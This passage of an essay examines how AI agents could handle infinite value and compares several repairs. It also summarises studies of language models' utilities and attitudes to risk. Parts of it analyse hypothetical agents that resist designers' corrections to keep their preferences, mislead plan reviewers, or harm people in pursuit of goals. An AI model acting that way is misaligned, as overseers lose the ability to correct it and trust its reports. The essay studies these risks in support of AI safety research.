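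Consider an endless row of people in a world that we have already described. We can pick out a person by writing their number in binary, with a run of zeros in front that shows how long the number is. Person 1 then takes one bit, persons 2 and 3 take three bits each, persons 4 to 7 take five bits each, and so on. The weights add up to

½ + 2 × ⅛ + 4 × 1/32 + … = ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1

although there are infinitely many people. In a finite world, picking out one of N people takes about log₂ N bits, which multiplies the weight by about 1/N. This is close to the leverage penalty, and it still works when N is infinite.

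As a theory of credences, UDASSA gives the agent a probability of being each observer. This does not end the paralysis, because the agent still adds up everyone's welfare equally. The agent's theory of value can also use these probabilities as weights, so that each person's welfare counts in proportion to their weight. If nobody's welfare can exceed some fixed limit, every world then has a finite total.

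A simple gamble shows the appeal of this step. Suppose you toss a coin until it lands tails, and you must choose whether to suffer if this takes more than 100 tosses or if it takes fewer than 100. The first option covers infinitely many possible results and the second only 99, but anyone would choose the first because its results are so improbable. Perhaps we should treat remote observers in an infinite world the same way. The comparison is imperfect, though, because only one of the coin's results will happen, whereas all the people in an infinite world exist.

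Carlsmith finds the verdicts of the weighted theory of value unattractive. In the row of people, suppose the first three are happy, with 1 unit each, and everyone else is miserable, with −1. The happy people count for ¾ and the infinitely many miserable ones for ¼, so the world comes out good. On this theory, moving happy people to places with shorter descriptions improves even a finite world, although nobody feels any different. As with discounting, the total is infinite again if welfare can grow as fast as the weights shrink. A defender could reply that a moment of experience can contain only a limited amount of pleasure, but this assumption about minds isn't part of the theory.

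The weights also depend on the programming language, and no program can compute the shortest description of every observer. Suppose that in the test case A would give one unit to each of 1,000 people, C would take one unit from each of them, and C's prize is one unit for each of infinitely many others. If it takes 40 bits to locate each of the 1,000, A is better than C whoever gets the prize. If it takes 60 bits, C is better when the winners' combined weight is more than about 0.002. Whether the agent helps or harms the 1,000 people would depend on description lengths that its designers cannot calculate.

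## Choosing where to put the repair when designing an AI

A ceiling on value, infinity shades and a credence of zero in infinite worlds all lead the agent in the test case to choose A, so any of the three would work if the agent never faced another choice. But its designers might pick a repair that turns out to be wrong. How easily they or the agent could then correct it depends partly on whether the repair changed the agent's values, its decision rule or its credences.

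### When the repair is wrong

As Bostrom argued, mistaken credences are the easiest to correct, provided the agent gives the truth some credence to begin with. New evidence can then correct them without anyone changing the agent's program. The agent also has a reason to look for such evidence, because accurate beliefs help it achieve whatever goals it has.

A credence of zero eliminates these advantages, and a steep leverage penalty almost eliminates them. People may also not notice the mistake, because the agent still predicts ordinary events well.

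No observation can contradict an agent's ceiling on value. Even if the agent reads in its designers' notes that they now consider the ceiling too low, and believes them, it has no reason to raise the ceiling unless its goal already includes doing what they want. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that agents by default have an incentive to preserve their preferences, even when these conflict with what the programmers intended.

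An agent can sometimes find fault with its own decision rule. The agent that ignored probabilities below 1 in 1,000 paid $5 to withdraw an offer it could have refused later. If it foresees this, it can use its own rule to work out that it would be $5 better off with a rule that made it refuse. An agent with infinity shades can't detect its mistake this way, because the mistake concerns the worlds it leaves out of the calculation.

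Testers may also have trouble finding the mistake. When no vast payoff is at stake, agents with a high ceiling, infinity shades or a prior that excludes infinity will nearly always make the same choices. They differ on gambles like C's, which nobody can stage in a laboratory, and on unusual cases such as research grants that depend on the size of the universe.

### Whether a broken agent would accept a repair

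Paralysis and fanaticism seem to call for different precautions. A paralysed agent has no motive to repair itself, since by its own calculation nothing would improve, while a fanatical agent has a motive to resist repair. To check this in the test case, suppose the designers offer to replace the agent's method of calculating just before it chooses. The agent evaluates the offer using its current method, and it knows which act it would choose under the new one.

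| The agent now | The designers' offer | Value of refusing | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed by a canonically infinite world | A ceiling, so that it chooses A | Undefined | Undefined |
| Fanatical, with infinite value only through C | A ceiling, so that it chooses A | ∞ | 1,000 |
| Has a ceiling | Hyperreal totals, so that it chooses C | 0.0009 | −0.0009 |
| Has infinity shades | Hyperreal totals, so that it chooses C | 900 | −900 |
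| Gives infinite value zero credence | A positive credence and hyperreal totals, so that it chooses C | 1,000 | −1,000 |

The paralysed agent has no motive to accept or refuse the repair. People could repair it without a struggle if its program happened to leave them alone, but they can't rely on this, because the agent also has no reason to avoid harming them while they work. As in the choice between A, B and C, its action may depend on the order in which its options are listed.

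The fanatical agent would give up any finite amount to stop the repair if the repair removed every chance of an infinite good. But if the agent thinks there is even a 10⁻³⁰ chance that its designers will create infinite value without its help, accepting the repair also has infinite expected value, and ordinary totals favour neither accepting nor resisting. An agent with hyperreal totals would compare the two chances. It would resist if it trusted its own gamble more, and hand over control if it trusted its designers more. It would be unwise to build an agent whose safety depends on which it trusts more.

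The agents that already have a repair also have a reason to keep it, which is a problem if the repair is wrong. But they expect to lose only a finite amount by giving it up. The agent with infinity shades expects to lose 1,800 units by accepting the change, so its designers could persuade it by promising to create more than 1,800 units elsewhere, while no finite offer would persuade the fanatical agent.

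Designers therefore have a reason to want what Soares and Fallenstein call *corrigible* reasoning, whichever part of the agent they repair. A corrigible agent reasons as if it were incomplete and might be dangerously flawed, so it does not resist correction. Nobody had a satisfactory formal account of such reasoning when Soares and Fallenstein wrote their research agenda.

### Specifying the answer in advance

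Soares and Fallenstein wrote their agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very capable AI safe. The agenda concentrates on problems they think we can't safely delegate to machines, including decision theory.

A system could become extremely capable while still making decisions badly. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that two standard versions of decision theory fail to describe the ideal that an artificial system should approximate. They give the example of an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should cooperate, because the copy is certain to make the same choice. Standard causal reasoning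 treats the copy's choice as fixed and recommends betrayal, yet it still seems powerful enough to support a smarter-than-human system.

An agent can be excellent at prediction and planning in finite problems and still have no sensible way to rank worlds that contain infinite value.

Soares and Fallenstein also doubt that testing is enough. In one experiment, a program searching for a circuit that would produce a regular signal found one that passed the test in an unexpected way, by working as a radio and picking up signals from nearby computers. A more capable system could find far stranger solutions in situations where it hadn't been tested, so Soares and Fallenstein want a formal understanding of why it should behave well.

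They add that it is risky to delegate a task before we know exactly what it is. For example, someone who understood probability theory could ask a machine for better approximations to ideal reasoning, while someone who didn't could only ask it to find good ways to change its mind, and would have trouble judging the answer.

Specifying the treatment of infinity in advance is difficult mainly because there is no agreed treatment. Soares and Fallenstein compare their work to the theory behind computer chess, which describes the game as a tree of possible moves. But chess programmers already knew what counted as winning, whereas philosophers disagree even about whether a well-designed agent facing infinite values should choose A or C. Designers who settled the question now might make a mistaken view permanent. Soares and Fallenstein would leave some problems to early smarter-than-human systems,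 if people could trust those systems' research enough.

### Leaving the answer to later reasoning

Paul Christiano, who proved the impossibility result for unbounded utilities, argues in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* that we may be able to delegate decision theory to an AI. We would normally ask an agent to maximise the expected value of the world, given its act. To make this precise, we need a prior over worlds and a theory of what would happen if the agent did something. Christiano instead assigns values directly to acts:

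U′(a) = how good I would judge act *a* to be after an idealised process of reflection

The agent then picks the act with the highest expected U′. Its designers don't have to choose a decision theory or a prior, because the reflection would include working them out. Until then, the agent acts on its best guesses about what we would conclude.

This avoids the problem of infinite value only if the judgements themselves are finite. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.999 that we would favour A on reflection, and 0.001 that we would find C infinitely good. The expected U′ of C is then 0.001 × ∞, which is infinite, so the agent chooses C. Now suppose we must give our judgements on a scale from 0 to 100. If we favour A, we score A at 90 and C at 0, and if we favour C, we score A at 0 and C at 100. Then

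Expected U′(A) = 0.999 × 90 + 0.001 × 0 = 89.91

Expected U′(C) = 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.1

and the agent chooses A. The scale limits our verdicts on acts and leaves open how good a world can be. But the designers have still decided in advance that a small chance of our finding C infinitely good should not determine what the agent does.

Christiano himself doubts that a real system will just calculate a number for every act and pick the highest, since it must also decide what to think about. Its design might depend on maximising the expected value of the world as an organising principle, and U′ might not work as a substitute. He considers this the best reason to study decision theory today, though a weaker one than people often assume.

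Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses a related approach, in which the AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. If people also had to approve its plans, they would probably reject a plan to destroy 1,000 units for a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. They would be less likely to notice the research council's mistake, because a grant to one group of physicists looks like an ordinary decision. Reviewers also depend on an honest description of the plan, and a fanatical agent has a reason to mislead them if doing so makes C more likely to go ahead.

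How long we can postpone the problem of infinite value depends on the AI's design. A system that follows instructions might do useful work for many years before infinite stakes affected an important choice, and it could help people study the problem in the meantime. An agent that adds up value over the whole world can't postpone the problem, because its first calculation already includes the infinite world.

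The possibility of infinite resources may also be a reason to favour safety over speed in building such systems. If undiscovered physics would let a superintelligent system use unlimited resources, a fatal mistake could lose us an infinite future, whereas a delay of a few years would lose only a finite amount of value. This doesn't follow under every repair, since a ceiling or a discount makes both losses finite, and infinity shades remove the infinite future from the comparison. Where it does follow, the argument is fanatical, because it would justify waiting a million years to reduce the risk by one in a trillion, as long as waiting didn't add a similar risk.

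Designers who can't decide between moral theories might have the agent weight each theory's values by its credence in that theory and add the results. A single theory with infinite or undefined values can make the whole sum infinite or undefined, just as a single unbounded theory makes it unbounded. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.99 in a theory of duties that gives A 10 points and C −10, and a credence of 0.01 in a theory that adds up welfare in a canonically infinite world. A's score is then 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (∞ − ∞), which is undefined, and so is C's. If the second theory instead values A at 1,000, B at 0 and C at ∞, the agent chooses C, however little credence it gives that theory. We could rescale each theory so that its best act scores 1 and its worst scores 0, but A would then score 1,000/∞ = 0, the same as B, and the theory would no longer favour A over B. Soares and Fallenstein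 add that an agent that learns its values under a framework for moral uncertainty would still have an incentive to resist changes to the framework, even if it was flawed.

### How far present systems fit the model

Today's language models have no explicit total to maximise, but they might still choose as if they had one, and researchers have begun to test this.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In the largest models, preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled groups of three outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its prizes. In open-ended questions, such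 as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

These results suggest coherent preferences, but not a goal that adds up lives and counts each one the same. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity N of some good, a curve of the form *a* × ln N + *b* often fitted the models' utilities very well. On this curve, each doubling of the quantity adds the same amount of utility. An agent that followed it exactly would give up a tenth of its stock for a one-in-a-trillion chance at a prize only if the prize multiplied the stock by a number with about 46 billion digits. But because a logarithm has no upper limit, an infinite prize would still outweigh everything else, and finite prizes that grew fast enough would bring back the St Petersburg problem.

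The way the models discount future rewards would not keep totals finite either. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose between $1,000 now and other amounts after 1 to 60 months. Its choices fitted a *hyperbolic* discount curve, on which the weight of a reward *t* months away shrinks roughly like 1/*t* when *t* is large. The sum of these weights is infinite, so a constant reward that lasted forever would have an infinite total. We don't know whether the same curve would describe choices about much longer periods.

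Larger models were also less favourable towards futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values.

Other studies disagree about how well expected utility describes the models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models accept or decline contracts for tasks, and found their decisions approximately rational given their own estimates of how likely they were to succeed. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports patterns from prospect theory, which describes how people's choices depart from expected utility, for instance when someone rewords the options. The studies may disagree partly because they tested different models. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with people and with an agent that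 maximises expected payoff, and found that reasoning models and conversational models formed two distinct groups.

Newer models follow the expected-value formula more closely on simple gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15. They estimated that GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which they count as perfect neutrality towards risk. Newer models also tended to give the same answer however the question was worded. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both trends arise because newer models increasingly calculate the expected value.

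This doesn't mean the models maximise expected value in general. As the gamble's expected value rose from $10 to $10 million, the four frontier models tested became more cautious. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol would accept about 8 percent less than the expected value to avoid the risk, and Claude Sonnet 5 would accept about 24 percent less.

Models also differ in whether they treat a number as something to maximise. In one scenario, an AI system chooses how many of every 100 decisions it may make without human review. Claude Opus 5, in one response, took a guaranteed 14 over a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. It wrote that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight could catch its errors. When the guaranteed number was 34, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated the average and took the gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations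 may not reveal the real causes of a model's choices.

All the gambles in that study had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues leave tiny chances of extreme payoffs to future work. The closest test is *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026), which gave 28 models the St Petersburg game. It concludes that models can show human-like caution without deciding the way people do. A low bid for the game is therefore weak evidence that a model has bounded utility, especially because the puzzle and its usual answers are famous.

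### Current proposals for risk-averse AI

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that companies should train AIs to value each extra dollar, or each extra unit of computing power, less than the one before. Their aim is to make it affordable to pay AIs with bad goals to cooperate with people. An AI with wealth *w* in dollars would ideally have the utility

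u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

which has the same shape as the ceiling in the test case. Suppose the AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, and a 51 percent chance of receiving a payment of *x* dollars if it cooperates. Since its utility can never exceed 1, it cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires a payment of about $394. If the AI valued every extra dollar equally, people would have to offer it more than half the universe.

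Thornley and MacAskill think a sophisticated AI would have little reason to abandon such odd preferences, because they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and are immune to the usual money pumps. If limited computing power made an AI fall short of these standards, changing its preferences would not fix that.

Training has only partly produced this caution. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. With the best methods, its rate of choosing the safe, cooperative option rose from 2 percent to about 70 percent. The caution carried over at least partially across 98 orders of magnitude, but not consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe.

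Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they were always given that description. They then changed the format of the test, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger task. The best versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice in 90 and 95 percent of cases, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on the original format. On two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. One of the Gemma models became too cautious, and all four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly.

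The proposed utility function is bounded above but not below, so large losses can dominate the calculations of even an AI trained perfectly to follow it. Such an AI would refuse the whole universe if the offer came with a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing $2,800. An agent's financial losses may be limited to what it owns. But if the same function applied to the welfare of the world, any chance of infinite harm would outweigh every possible benefit, and the value of a canonically infinite world would still be undefined.

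Thornley and MacAskill warn of a finite version of this danger, in which a risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a small risk of something even worse. They therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare. They think this risk aversion is better suited to AIs that follow instructions within set limits.
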